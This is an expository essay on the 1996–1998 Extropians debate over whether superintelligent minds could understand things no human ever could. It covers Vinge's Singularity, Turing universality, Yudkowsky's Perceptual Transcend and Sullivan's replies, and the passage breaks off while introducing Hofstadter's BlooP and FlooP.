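# Could Superintelligent Minds Understand Things Humans Never Could?

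## What the question asks and where it came from

In December 1996, two subscribers to the Extropians mailing list disagreed about whether a superintelligent being would have thoughts no human could ever grasp. The Extropians were a loose circle who hoped technology would free people from most of their natural limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, described such minds as "incomprehensible from any human standpoint". Damien Sullivan, who posted as Twirlip of Greymist (1996), replied in the same thread that a mind able to carry out any computation can, with enough patience, follow any other mind. Neither man disputed that minds far above the human level might one day exist, but each thought the other's position looked like faith.

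### Vinge's Powers

Both men called these minds Powers. The word comes from *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), a science fiction novel by Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. The novel's galaxy has zones whose laws of physics limit how intelligent anything there can be. Humans and many alien peoples live in the Beyond, and the Powers live in the Transcend, the zone outside it. A civilisation that advances far enough can become a Power, and its former neighbours then have no idea what it is doing. The Extropians adopted the word for any superintelligence far above the human level.

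A year after the novel, Vinge made the same suggestion in earnest in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He argued that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years, possibly through artificial intelligence, large computer networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He called the point at which such intelligence begins to drive events the Singularity, and defined it as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had already run into this difficulty when they tried to extrapolate carefully and met "an opaque wall across the future".

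Vinge also distinguished two ways a mind could be superhuman. A humanlike mind that ran a million times faster would have what he called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would be a difference in kind, though he admitted he could not say precisely what it would be. To illustrate this, he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and consider whether a thousand years of dog life would ever add up to one human insight.

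The strength of Vinge's claim is less clear than his tone suggests. If people must throw away their models, they cannot forecast what comes next, but they might still make sense of it afterwards. The essay goes much further when it closes with a remark by the physicist Freeman Dyson about mind that has passed "beyond the scale of our comprehension". Two years after the Yudkowsky–Sullivan exchange, Vinge summarized his point on the Extropians list by saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past" (*15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, 1998). "Less understandable" suggests a difference of degree, but in the same discussion he guessed that the change would be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, or a goldfish and a human.

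Sullivan had no objection to the modest reading. In a post of 3 December 1996, he gave the deliberately silly example of someone who converts the whole Earth into a giant brain for himself and uses it to win one particular game of FreeCell, a computer solitaire. Sullivan observed that anyone could understand what had happened, and could have thought of it, but he would still call it a Singularity. He rejected the strong reading, in which what follows is entirely beyond human comprehension.

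### Turing machines and universality

Sullivan's reply depends on mathematics from 1936, when the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device, the Turing machine, to define precisely what it means to work something out by a fixed procedure. The device has an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A finite table of rules determines everything it does. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move, and the state to enter next.

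The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* includes a machine with four working states that adds two whole numbers. On its tape, n + 1 strokes represent the number n, so that zero also leaves a mark, and a blank separates the two numbers. For 2 + 1, the tape starts as 111011, where 0 stands for a blank. In its first state, the machine erases the leftmost stroke and steps right. In its second, it moves right to the middle blank and replaces it with a stroke. In its third, it returns to the left end. In its fourth, it erases one more stroke and halts. After ten steps, the tape reads 001111, and its four strokes represent 3. The rules contain nothing about numbers or addition. The people who set up the tape supply that interpretation, and a person could follow the rules without knowing that they add anything.

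The adding machine can only add. More surprisingly, Turing showed that a single machine, the universal Turing machine, can do the work of all the others. One region of its tape holds the rules of some other machine, written in a code of letters, and a second region holds a running record of that machine's tape contents, head position and state. The universal machine reads the latest entry in the record, finds the coded rule that applies, writes the next entry as the rule prescribes, and repeats. For this it needs only to find, mark, compare and copy symbols. It adds when given the adding machine's code, and it can do the work of a different machine when given that machine's code, without any change to its own rules.

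Ordinary computers work on the same principle, and Sullivan suspected that people do too. In *Re: Extropian Form Letter* (1996), the post of 1 December that began the dispute, he wrote that he was leaning toward "a vague idea" of universal machines that are also aware of themselves. He thought that if humans belong to that class, the Singularity loses its philosophical point but keeps much of its practical one. He recognized that many Turing machines, such as the adding machine, are not universal and could never run another machine's program.

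In 1936 a "computer" was a person, typically someone who did sums by rote for a living, and Turing designed his machine as an idealised picture of that person at work. He and the American logician Alonzo Church independently proposed what is now called the Church–Turing thesis, which states that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a definite procedure can calculate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a definite procedure consists of a finite number of exact instructions and, if followed without error, produces its result in a finite number of steps. A person could carry it out with only paper and pencil, and it demands "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity". No one can strictly prove the thesis, because it equates an informal notion with a formal one. But nobody has found a counterexample, and several quite different definitions of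 computation turned out to cover exactly the same functions.

The thesis puts no limit on time or memory. A function counts as computable even if the calculation would take longer than the stars will last. The tape never runs out, and some computable functions would need more storage than all the atoms in the universe could supply. A result about what is computable in this sense may therefore have no bearing on what anyone could finish computing.

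The thesis also does not imply that minds are computers. The philosopher Jack Copeland calls that inference the Church–Turing fallacy. In the blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a contributor to an encyclopedia of the philosophy of science describes being astonished to find it in their own entry, which moves straight from Turing's thesis to the claim that computers "can reproduce mental processes". The thesis covers what people can do by rote. Whether all thinking is a process of that kind, in humans or in Powers, needs a separate argument. If a Power's thinking were not a computation, a universal machine would not give humans a way to follow it.

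Another gap is that the thesis concerns only which results a procedure can reach, and two programs can reach the same results in very different ways. So even if a person could run a Power's program from start to finish, no theorem about computability establishes what the person would have understood by the end.

### Five things "understand" can mean

The question is hard partly because people use "understand" for at least five different achievements. A human trying to understand a Power might manage some of them but not others.

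Predicting how a mind will behave can take surprisingly little understanding of it. Hal Finney, another member of the list, pointed out in the 1998 discussion that butterflies keep away from large animals, including people, and that lice, fleas and roaches have long thrived around humans. These insects have no real understanding, but their instincts amount to a rough model of the world that predicts human behavior well enough for an insect's few purposes. Finney expected that people could foresee some of what posthumans would do in much the same way, without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

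The separate question of executing a mind's steps came up on the list two weeks after the original exchange, when a member named James Rogers insisted that he understood computers thoroughly because he had designed and made simple chips. John Clark (1996), in *Singularity worship*, asked him what 5203 to the power of 127 was. Rogers answered that he could calculate it, "albeit pretty slowly", and could show what the transistors were doing at any single operation. The result has 472 digits. Rogers knew the mechanism and could have run it by hand, but he could not say in advance what the result would be. The butterfly, by contrast, can make some predictions but doesn't know the mechanism.

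Clark's next post, *Singularity Worship* (1996), raised the stakes: could Rogers find the prime factors as well? The universe would end first, in Clark's opinion. As it happens he had picked a bad number, and the way in which it is bad brings out two further senses of the word. The number 5203 is 11 × 11 × 43. Anyone can check that conclusion with a line of multiplication, without the least idea of how somebody arrived at it. A person who also grasps the reasons can go further. Multiplying a number by itself never introduces a new prime, so the only prime factors of Clark's enormous number are 11 and 43, and there is no need to write out the 472 digits to know it. (Clark would have been on much safer ground with a number of the same length made from two very large primes.)

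That leaves inventing the idea oneself. Yudkowsky called an idea inventable for a mind that can come up with it on its own, and comprehensible for a mind that can grasp it once somebody shows it. He thought the gap between the two was "somewhat like" the gap between P and NP in computer science. P is, roughly, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. The comparison captures why understanding an idea is usually easier than inventing it. But it blurs the difference between checking an answer and grasping the reasons for it, since a student can confirm every line of a proof and still have no idea why the theorem is true.

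Sullivan thanked Yudkowsky for the terms and used them to state his own position, that Powers would be vastly better than humans at inventing but no better at comprehending.

Separating these senses shows that the two men agreed on more than either seems to have noticed. Both granted that Powers would invent things that humans could not, at least in any reasonable time. Yudkowsky even granted that humans could execute a Power's steps, though it would take "billions of years of labor". Sullivan replied, "You've just conceded my points, or I've never understood yours." He treated the ability to simulate a Power as enough. Yudkowsky did not, because he held that human brains could simulate a Power's basic concepts and still fail to comprehend them. They still disagreed about whether someone who can execute every step can always eventually grasp the reasons.

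### Three strengths of the claim

"No human could understand it" also varies in strength, depending on how much time and equipment the human gets.

The weakest version is practical incomprehensibility, in which the thing is beyond humans in the time available. For example, a person can use a truth table to test whether a logical formula is true whatever the facts may be. The table has one row for every combination of true and false among the formula's basic statements, and the person checks each row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this as its standard example of a method that needs no insight, and adds that in practice it becomes unworkable beyond a few statements. Each row is easy to check, but each new statement doubles the number of rows. Sixty statements produce about a billion billion rows, and a person checking one per second would need some 36 billion years, more than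 twice the age of the universe.

Unaided incomprehensibility means that a human cannot understand something without external tools. In the 1998 discussion, Sullivan mentioned hearing that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747. This is hearsay, but it is easy to believe if that person has to hold the whole aircraft in mind at once. Engineers cope because they have drawings, manuals, computers and each other. Sullivan described paper as "an important cognitive enhancement", since people can store information on it instead of remembering it, which leaves the brain free to think.

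Something is absolutely incomprehensible if no human could understand it, however long they worked at it and whatever notes they used. The usual illustration is Vinge's dog. A faster mind or a longer life would not enable it to learn calculus, because the dog lacks something other than time.

Hardly anyone disputes the practical version. Sullivan himself conceded that his point about universal machines might be "practically irrelevant" to a human facing a brain a thousand kilometres across. The unaided version causes little disagreement either, because Turing's clerk has paper and pencil from the start and nobody on the list proposed excluding them. The main disagreement is over the absolute version. The incomprehensibility claim is that Powers would understand some things that no human could ever understand. The universality claim is that humans can understand whatever any other mind can,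 given enough time and notes.

Sullivan accepted that absolute barriers exist. He also used the example of the dog, giving it a billion years where Vinge had given it a thousand, and agreed that it would never reach human-level thought. The disagreement is over whether a human compared with a Power is like the dog or more like a very slow computer compared with a very fast one.

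## The case that Powers would understand what humans cannot

In his post of 3 December 1996, Yudkowsky explained why he thought a human next to a Power was like the dog. He began by quoting a definition of smartness from his own essay *Staring*, and then described how engineers might build a mind one whole step smarter than a human. His explanation did not depend on how fast a Power would think or how much it could remember.

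### Four grades of smartness

On this definition, a mind's smartness depends on what it sees as obvious, what it sees as obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. These four grades rest on the idea that thoughts have parts. The smallest parts are semantic primitives, notions that a mind grasps whole and combines into larger structures. For most adults, the idea of a triangle is a primitive, while the proof that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles is a structure. A mind may reach a primitive or a structure by itself, or may grasp it only when someone else explains it.

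| | The mind gets there by itself | The mind follows once someone shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic primitives | Obvious | Obvious in retrospect |
| Structures built from primitives | Inventable | Comprehensible |

An old puzzle illustrates the top row. You cut two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard and try to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two neighboring squares. People often try for a long time without working out whether it's possible, until someone mentions the colors. It's impossible because every domino covers one white square and one black square, but opposite corners have the same color, so the cut board has 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. People who have heard the reason usually wonder how they missed it. The bottom row is more familiar, since many mathematicians can work through a long published proof that they would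 never have invented.

Yudkowsky's comparison with P (problems that can be solved quickly) and NP (problems whose answers can be checked quickly) applied to both of these gaps. Suppose a person wants to know whether some of the numbers 14, 23, 37, 41, 58, 66, 79 and 92 add up to exactly 201. There are 256 possible selections, and without a better method the person has to try them one by one. Checking that 23 + 41 + 58 + 79 = 201 is much easier. Each extra number on the list doubles the number of selections, so a list of a hundred long numbers has more than a million trillion trillion, yet a person could still check a proposed selection in an afternoon. No one has found a method that solves every puzzle of this kind quickly, or proved that none exists.

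The comparison does little to support the claim that humans could never understand some things. A problem belongs to NP only if its solutions can be checked quickly. If everything a Power discovered were like that, humans would seldom make the discoveries themselves but could confirm any that a Power showed them, which is roughly what Sullivan believed. Given enough time, a human could even find the right selection unaided by trying every one.

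Some answers are hard even to check. Suppose a Power announces that White can force a win from some chess position. A complete proof has to give White's reply to every move Black might make at every turn. If Black always has thirty legal moves, a proof that goes ten moves deep covers about 590 trillion lines of play. A person could check any one of them but could not check them all in a lifetime. Humans cannot confirm the Power's claim by hand, but the obstacle is still the amount of work. Sullivan had already granted this kind of practical incomprehensibility.

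### The Perceptual Transcend

Yudkowsky's main argument concerned what he called a Perceptual Transcend, in which the structures of one generation of minds become the semantic primitives of the next.

A human mathematician assembles a proof from simpler ideas, and the effort of keeping them all in mind limits what she can build. A mind with enough computing power could do this assembly automatically, below the level of attention, much as the human visual system turns patches of light into a scene. It would see the proof without having to construct it. Anything humans could invent would be obvious to it, and anything they could comprehend would be obvious in retrospect. Its attention would be free to build further structures out of whole proofs. Yudkowsky expected such a mind to perceive all of human knowledge in a single flash, the way a person takes in a picture.

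Strong chess players have gone through something like this on a small scale. In the middle of a game, a beginner sees two dozen pieces on separate squares, while a master sees a castled king behind its pawns, a pinned knight, and a pair of rooks on an open file. If a teacher demonstrates a sacrifice that forces checkmate in three moves, the beginner can follow each move but could not have found the sacrifice himself. The master may spot it at a glance. The psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon reported in 1973 that a master who looked at a position from a real game for five seconds could put back far more of the pieces than a beginner could, but that this advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. Years of play had taught the master to see familiar groups of pieces as single units, though his eyesight and general memory were no better than the beginner's.

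Yudkowsky's next mind would have units of that kind for everything people know. His later essay about life after the Singularity, *Singularity Analysis* (1998), describes an imagined halfway stage in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov is merged with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997. In a loose merger, Kasparov wonders how he could get a queen to a certain square, loses awareness for a fraction of a second while the machine examines a million moves, and comes back with the answer. In a tighter one, his perception of each position already includes the results of the million possibilities. He still considers only a dozen positions, but they are the most plausible ones five moves ahead.

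In 1996 Yudkowsky thought a Perceptual Transcend would be "fairly easy to engineer" with a great deal of computing power, and that a single one would effectively be a Singularity. He doubted that another would follow, because he had come up with the idea in about thirty seconds and Powers could probably find something better.

He was less sure that the new mind would think in new ways, and he called it an open question whether anyone could invent "a qualitatively new layer of semantic structures." If nobody could, he suggested, engineers could let the mind build structures of the old human type out of the new primitives, and it should then be able to evolve more suitable types for itself. If that failed too, computing power would at least allow a mind to perceive all human knowledge at once. He called a version of this the worst case, in which machinery automates all progress and nobody consciously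 creates anything.

### New truths or quicker access to old ones

Yudkowsky concluded from this model that Powers would have semantic primitives "that our brains are inadequate to comprehend". His definition does not establish this. In a Perceptual Transcend, the new mind's primitives are the old minds' structures, and the old minds are human. Humans can therefore already comprehend each of the first new primitives, though no single human comprehends all of them. Anything humans cannot comprehend must be among the structures that the Power later builds.

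Whether those are out of reach depends on what a bigger unit of thought does for the mind that has it. In the domino puzzle, the idea of color replaces a long search with two sentences. It also settles the same question for every larger board with an even number of squares on each side, which no search could finish doing. But color isn't necessary. A square is white when its row and column numbers add up to an odd number, so anyone can rewrite the whole argument in terms of rows and columns. Logicians have proved more generally that if a new term has an explicit definition in the old vocabulary, adding it makes proofs shorter but doesn't let anyone prove a statement in the old vocabulary that they couldn't prove before.

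A Perceptual Transcend in the strict sense is an enormous set of such definitions, with the unpacking done automatically. It would give a mind much faster access to what follows from human ideas, and in principle a human with enough paper could unpack everything it concluded. But the amount of writing grows quickly. If each of the mind's primitives combines five simpler ones, and each of those combines five more, then after ten layers a single primitive unpacks into nearly ten million of the simplest pieces. A human who wrote them all out could check each step and still not grasp the whole. This is good support for practical and unaided incomprehensibility, but it gives little support to absolute incomprehensibility, because nothing in the definition stops a human from learning the intermediate ideas one layer at a time, as people do when they learn chess or algebra.

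Yudkowsky conceded that humans could simulate a Power, given billions of years, and called Sullivan's point about Turing machines "practically irrelevant" to the scenario. Both remarks fit the weaker reading. To support the absolute claim, he needed a Power to have some concept that no human could learn, however good the teaching. The most likely source of such a concept was the qualitatively new kind of structure, which he had left open.

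Yudkowsky's 1998 essay contains a better candidate. People can mentally rotate solid objects with little effort because part of the brain is specialized for vision. Nobody has an equivalent for computer code, so programmers have to reason through it, as if they were doing geometry without being able to picture a shape. Yudkowsky imagined an AI with a "codic cortex" that perceived code directly and found errors as easily as a person notices a crooked picture. Humans can gain new chunks through practice, but not a new brain region. If some concepts require a brain region that humans lack, humans will never have them.

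The analogy leaves open whether someone without the faculty misses any truths or only the ease of getting to them. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight at about the age of one and became a professor of mathematics at Cambridge, where he lectured on optics. He never knew what light looked like to other people, but he understood its geometry well enough to teach it to students who could see. (He presumably still had the brain areas that sighted people use for vision, so his case is only a rough guide to a mind without them.)

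*Singularity Analysis* also describes smartness in terms of smaller units. Yudkowsky suggested that extra neurons for some ability would give a mind a finer grain of perception, letting it break a concept into its constituents almost instantly and work on those. He compared six billion humans who know a trillion words with an AI that has heard only a hundred but has worked out the concept of a letter. Despite its far smaller experience, the AI can spell words it has never met. Smaller units are a more promising route to something new than bigger chunks, because a vocabulary of whole words, however large, doesn't contain the idea of spelling. Still, literate adults explain letters to small children every day. The example is about who thinks of the idea first, and Sullivan never denied that Powers would do so before humans.

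### The 1998 argument against Sullivan

Later in the essay, Yudkowsky argues against Sullivan by name and concludes, without qualification, that the Singularity is beyond human comprehension. His earlier remark that he does not mean "to advocate either unknowability or Singularity-worship" is easy to misread as contradicting this. It comes from a passage about how capable a human-level AI would be at improving its own program, and he meant that this particular argument did not rely on mystery.

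In Yudkowsky's restatement, Sullivan's patient human has a very sharp pencil and a very large piece of paper, but would die of old age a billion times over before finishing. He called the claim that such a person could understand any computable process mathematically "flat wrong", but added that this was much better than being too vague to be wrong.

Yudkowsky's counterexample is a process whose output no Turing machine with fewer than a quintillion (10¹⁸) states can produce. Four states are enough to add two whole numbers. A human with unlimited time and paper could still carry out the machine's steps, but would understand the process no better than silicon atoms understand the chip they make up. He put the number of synapses in a human brain at about 10¹⁴, ten thousand times fewer than the machine's states. The brain could represent small pieces of the process but never its overall behavior,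 and he held that it could not understand what it could not represent.

Yudkowsky's arithmetic is reasonable, but his conclusion depends on where understanding has to happen. He shows that the whole process won't fit inside one human brain, which establishes only unaided incomprehensibility. He also meant to rule out a human with unlimited paper, and that requires assuming that people understand only what they can hold in their heads all at once. Engineers who design an airliner from drawings and manuals seem to understand it without doing that.

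It is also unclear what the Power would understand. If no smaller machine gives the same output, no shorter program captures the whole process. A quintillion random digits would meet that condition, and a Power that memorized them would know a great deal without understanding anything that a human had missed. For the example to work, the process has to be large and also have a lot of structure, as a living body does. A Power could then find patterns in it, but each pattern is simpler than the whole, and a human might be able to learn them separately.

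Yudkowsky doubted that real Powers would bother with quintillion-state processes, and his second argument doesn't depend on size. He thought a sufficiently smart mind could write a short program that a human could read in full and still not understand. Good programmers remove repetition from their code by moving any regularity into a smaller piece that the rest of the program calls. The better they do this, the harder the code is to follow. In a program written by a Power, a few dozen components might interact on so many levels that no human could model how they worked together. Yudkowsky called this property causal density. He thought the important question was how much of it human minds could handle, and that it hardly mattered whether a process was computable.

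This comes closer to absolute incomprehensibility than anything in the 1996 post. Writing things down doesn't help with a program that already fits on a page, and more time helps only if the reader can make some progress. But Yudkowsky wrote only that there "might be" hard limits on the density of the models a human can understand, and he gave no example of a program beyond them and no way to measure a program's density. A defender of universality can reply that people routinely analyze dense things by naming the parts and studying two or three interactions before adding the next. For Yudkowsky to be right, there must be programs on which that method never makes progress.

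The essay describes a second obstacle, which Yudkowsky called the simplicity barrier. Most of what people take for granted about life comes from evolution, from the physics of everyday objects, or from competition and cooperation among rivals, and he expected superintelligences to do away with all three. For instance, a basketball in flight traces a mathematically simple curve using a gigantic number of particles, and a superintelligence that wanted the curve would just calculate it. People who ask how the Singularity will alter the world therefore start in the wrong place, because they take today's world as the default.

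That may be a good reason to distrust forecasts, but it doesn't show that the new arrangements would be hard to understand once someone saw them. They might be easier to understand, with so much historical clutter gone. Yudkowsky partly conceded this when he wrote that he might even bet on Powers' outward behavior obeying a few simple rules that anyone could understand. His final claim is therefore narrower than the slogan at the end of the essay. He thought minds at the current human level would never comprehend superintelligence "in the internal processes if not necessarily the external goals".

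### Later versions of the argument

Yudkowsky's *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), on whether immortal superintelligences would get bored, includes a short thought experiment in which Carol, a human-level person, works through the steps of a Turing machine whose program is a superintelligence having fun. She is soon bored, because the steps are repetitive and she can't see the higher levels of organization in what she is running. This is a convincing description of what executing the steps is like. But it would be an argument for absolute incomprehensibility only if Carol could never learn to see those levels, perhaps by stopping now and then to study the tape, and Yudkowsky doesn't discuss whether she could.

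The same essay describes smarter minds as better generalizers. A human who has solved an ordinary Rubik's Cube may think a four-dimensional version is a new problem, while a smarter mind recognizes it as the old one and loses interest. Yudkowsky argued that each step up in intelligence makes old problems look alike and opens up a larger space of new problems that the mind can comprehend. He thought the move from apes to humans suggested that this space grows exponentially, but admitted that he didn't have the mathematics to show it. He was also more guarded about the Singularity here than in 1998, writing that no aspect of it was "knowably understandable". This means humans might understand it perfectly well but can't be sure of that beforehand.

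He returned to the subject in *Complex Novelty* (2008), a blog post that begins with a character from *Permutation City*, a novel by the Australian science fiction writer Greg Egan. The character, Peer, is a human mind running on a computer. He has contributed to group theory, written more than three hundred comic operas and spent 67 years on the human brain, and he is now happily carving his 162,329th table leg. Yudkowsky was horrified. He took the scene to mean that a human-level mind could use up everything worth doing, and he connected this with Egan's belief that humans can understand anything understandable. (A reader objected under the post that Peer hasn't run out of challenges. Software in the novel assigns him new passions at random, and table legs happened to come up.)

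Yudkowsky disagreed with Egan. He wrote that some insights are impossible to understand "without having a brain of sufficient size and sufficient design", and he saw no reason why humans should be at the maximum, or why there should be a maximum. His main example is the Rubik's Cube. A newcomer struggling with the cube can discover operators, which are sequences of moves that swap a few pieces and leave nearly everything else in place. She can then think in whole operators instead of individual twists, much as the chess master thinks in groups of pieces. She can also learn parity from the cube, the odd-or-even reasoning that solves the domino puzzle, and her experience with it makes group theory easier to invent later. Yudkowsky was willing to bet that nobody could train a chimpanzee to solve a cube, let alone understand parity.

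Yudkowsky presented the need for a better brain as "a still higher octave" of the need for earlier insights, and his whole disagreement with Egan is over that step. People can learn an earlier insight, so needing one is a reason to study longer, but studying can't give anyone a bigger brain. The chimpanzee shows that brains matter up to some point, but Egan could accept that and still hold that humans are past it. Yudkowsky called this a deep topic and said he would not explore it further in the post, so his statement of the view is firmer than his argument for it.

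Another passage in the post, oddly, suggests that a patient human could work out quite a lot. It discusses the Busy Beaver problem, which is to find the greatest number of steps a Turing machine with a given number of states can run before halting, starting from a blank tape. The answer is 1 for one state, 6 for two, 21 for three, and 107 for four. No single procedure can give the answer for every number of states. In 2008 mathematicians believed that the answer for five was 47,176,870, and in 2024 an online collaboration proved it with the help of computer-checked proofs.

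The record-holding five-state, two-symbol machine is a real example of a program that is very short, with only ten rules, and very hard to understand. People did establish that no other five-state machine halts later, but it took decades and a great deal of software and shared notes. For larger machines, Yudkowsky suggested that each new record might exhibit a new and interesting kind of behavior. He added that with infinite time "you would even be able to notice this behavior", though you could never be certain that you had found the champion. Noticing a pattern is less than understanding it, a distinction he had drawn in 1998. Still, he presents time as the obstacle for a mind investigating these machines and doesn't mention brain design.

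A later form of the argument is based on differences among humans. On this view, some people could learn to carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, but could never be taught to understand linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Even with that ability, they could not represent some problems. Being able to run any program is therefore not enough for understanding everything, and people who do know linear algebra may be unable to understand something else. Nobody can say what that is, since anyone who could describe it properly would already understand it.

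If the premise is true, this is a serious problem for Sullivan, because it separates executing from comprehending in beings who clearly do both. But a student who fails linear algebra after a year may be unable to learn it, or may need a hundred hours for each idea that a classmate gets in one. A teacher in an ordinary classroom couldn't tell which. Poor teaching, a short attention span or a lack of interest can also produce the same result. To tell inability from slowness, someone would have to keep teaching the student for far longer than any school does and see whether progress stops or only becomes very slow. Without such evidence, the example shows that people differ greatly in how fast they learn, but the existence of an absolute barrier remains a guess.

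The best-known name for the idea is "quality superintelligence," from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom used it for a mind that is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. He distinguished it from a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but much faster, and a collective superintelligence, which is made up of many smaller minds working together. As an illustration, he pointed to people of otherwise normal intelligence who lack one particular ability, such as recognizing tunes. Perhaps all humans lack some other abilities, and nobody notices because no human has ever had them. This is the same idea as the codic cortex, without a proposal for building it. Bostrom claimed only that a quality superintelligence could grasp problems that, for all practical purposes, lie beyond the direct reach of the other two.

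## The case that a patient human could follow any mind

In *PHIL*, a short essay dated 29 November, Sullivan (1996) quoted Yudkowsky's statement that the Powers are beyond human comprehension. The statement ended "Get the picture?", and Sullivan answered, "No. I don't." He accepted that such Powers were possible, but he had seen nothing to suggest that believing in them was more than religious faith. He offered a rival thesis, which he admitted was vague: "All undamaged human beings, and other sentiences, share the same area of comprehensibility."

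### Computers and wristwatches

Sullivan explained the thesis by comparing machines. A home computer in 1996 might have 16 megabytes of memory, about four thousand times as much as a machine with 4 kilobytes, and its Pentium processor was far faster than Intel's 8086 from 1978. But the older machines could run programs too, and a patient owner with enough storage could get one to do the new computer's work. A wristwatch can't run programs, and making it bigger or faster wouldn't change that. Sullivan thought a Power would differ from a human only in speed and memory, as one computer differs from another. A human might think too slowly, or be unable to hold all the parts of an idea in memory, but a broad-minded person could understand anything a Power did, "given time and data".

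Sullivan found it hard to see how the universe could produce a problem beyond human comprehension "apart from existence", meaning the question of why there is something rather than nothing. Yudkowsky believed that Powers could answer that question. Sullivan didn't expect anyone to answer it, so he didn't see it as something Powers would know and humans couldn't.

In his essay, Sullivan also replied to the Perceptual Transcend, in which a new mind finds everything humans know obvious. He borrowed a picture from cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's book about mathematics and minds, *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). A square contains every truth, and a branching tree inside it contains the truths that a fixed procedure can list one by one. If the tree is all of human knowledge, a newborn Power that finds every branch obvious would add new ones much faster than people do. The new branches would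 still be inside the square, and Sullivan thought that a human with enough time and desire to learn could well follow them.

The picture is less reassuring than Sullivan made it sound. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no such tree can fill the square, because any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a machine could list leaves some truths about numbers unproved. Placing a Power's discoveries inside the square therefore shows only that they are true. Sullivan also needs a reason to think that humans can reach every branch a Power can, and the picture doesn't provide one.

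A longer version of the essay appeared two years later in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), a symposium that the economist Robin Hanson organized. Sullivan added a more useful example. Some researchers suspected that people find the number line obvious because they have a group of neurons laid out like one. A Power might have similar wiring for transfinite numbers, which mathematicians use for the sizes of infinite collections, and find them just as obvious. Sullivan thought such a Power would be "rather philosophically unprofound", since humans got to transfinite numbers by abstraction, without any wiring for them. This is a fair answer to the idea that every new concept needs a new brain region, because at least one very strange concept doesn't, but it can't rule out that others do.

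### From carrying out steps to understanding them

Sullivan never set his case out formally, but his posts from 1996 and 1998 supply all of these steps:

1. A Power's thinking is a computation.
2. A human with enough time and paper can carry out any computation.
3. So a human can carry out a Power's thinking.
4. So a human can come to understand a Power's thinking.

The disputed step is the last one, from carrying out to understanding.

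Sullivan took from his opponents the idea that a Power's thinking is a computation. In July 1998 he complained on the list about people who expected artificial intelligence research to produce a "magical" superintelligence. He said they used the Church–Turing thesis to argue that a computer could do whatever a brain does, then assumed that the machine would do something no computer could. Eugene Leitl, another member, said he couldn't follow the reasoning. Sullivan's point works well against Yudkowsky, who expected to write the program himself. It has less force against someone who doubts that brains are computers and expects Powers to come from biology, as Vinge thought possible.

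The physicist David Deutsch had already offered a broader reason. In a 1985 paper that helped found the theory of quantum computing, he proposed that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system, whatever it was made of. He was describing a quantum computer, but an ordinary computer can calculate everything a quantum computer can, though sometimes far more slowly. If Deutsch is right, any Power that is a finite physical object could be simulated, even if it grew from neurons. His proposal is a claim about physics that Turing's mathematics doesn't prove.

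Sullivan supported the second step by saying that people "can play universal Turing machine, which can compute anything", but added, "Unless we run out of memory." The same July 1998 post ends with his best-known version of the point: "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer."

Sullivan's inference is wrong as it stands. A computer's ability to emulate him would show that his mind is a computation, but not that it is a universal one. A universal Turing machine can emulate a simple machine that adds two numbers, for example, but the adding machine can't emulate the universal one. Better evidence that human minds are universal is that people can read a table of rules and apply them to marks on paper, which is all that a universal machine does. Sullivan admitted in the post that he had forgotten what the proofs in this area state.

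Sullivan also wavered about which people he meant. His essay describes "many of us" as universal machines, but its thesis covers every undamaged human being. That qualification makes the thesis hard to refute, because he could classify anyone who failed to learn the rules as damaged.

If Powers compute and people can carry out any computation, then people can carry out a Power's thinking. On 9 December 1996, Sullivan told Yudkowsky that his contention was "That we *can* simulate them at all". Michael Nielsen, a physicist on the list, objected in 1998 that simulating some quantum computations on an ordinary computer might take more resources than the observed universe could supply. Sullivan's claim, though, was about what is possible in principle, given enough paper.

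Yudkowsky granted much of this from the start. In his first reply, sent the day after Sullivan's essay, he wrote that a human with unlimited memory might need billions of lifetimes to reach "a distant causal comprehension" of something a Power had invented offhandedly. He compared it to tracing the activity of the visual part of a brain neuron by neuron. Someone who did that would know what caused what, but might never learn what the brain was seeing.

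In 1998 Sullivan wrote that assuming an AI could become something people are "intrinsically incapable of understanding" means assuming something beyond universal machines. That is true only if anyone who can run a program can also understand it, which is the point in dispute, and he gave no argument for it. He said the opposing view seemed "slightly incoherent" but that he didn't know whether he could prove it inconsistent.

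He expected superintelligences like the Minds that run a galactic civilization in Iain Banks's Culture novels. He thought they would be bigger and faster than people but understandable, "both in principle and (eventually) in detail". To illustrate "eventually", he imagined an old 8086 processor trying to break the codes of a much later chip that changed its keys every day. By the time the 8086 found a key, the key would be useless, but the 8086 would still have found it. The example may make understanding look easier than it is. A key is one item on a finite list, so a slow machine that tries every item must eventually find it. Nobody knows whether an understanding of a Power's mind is on any list that a human could search that way.

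### BlooP, FlooP and GlooP

Sullivan's reason for doubting that any higher kind of mind exists also came from Hofstadter's book. In it, Hofstadter invented two small programming languages, BlooP and FlooP, and imagined a third, GlooP.

BlooP is short for "bounded loop". Its programs can repeat instructions, but they must set a limit on each loop before it starts, so every program eventually stops. Addition and multiplication are built into the language. To raise 3 to the 4th power, a program uses one loop that starts with 1 and multiplies by 3 four times. BlooP can still compute most of the functions that number theorists study, including one that gives the nth prime.

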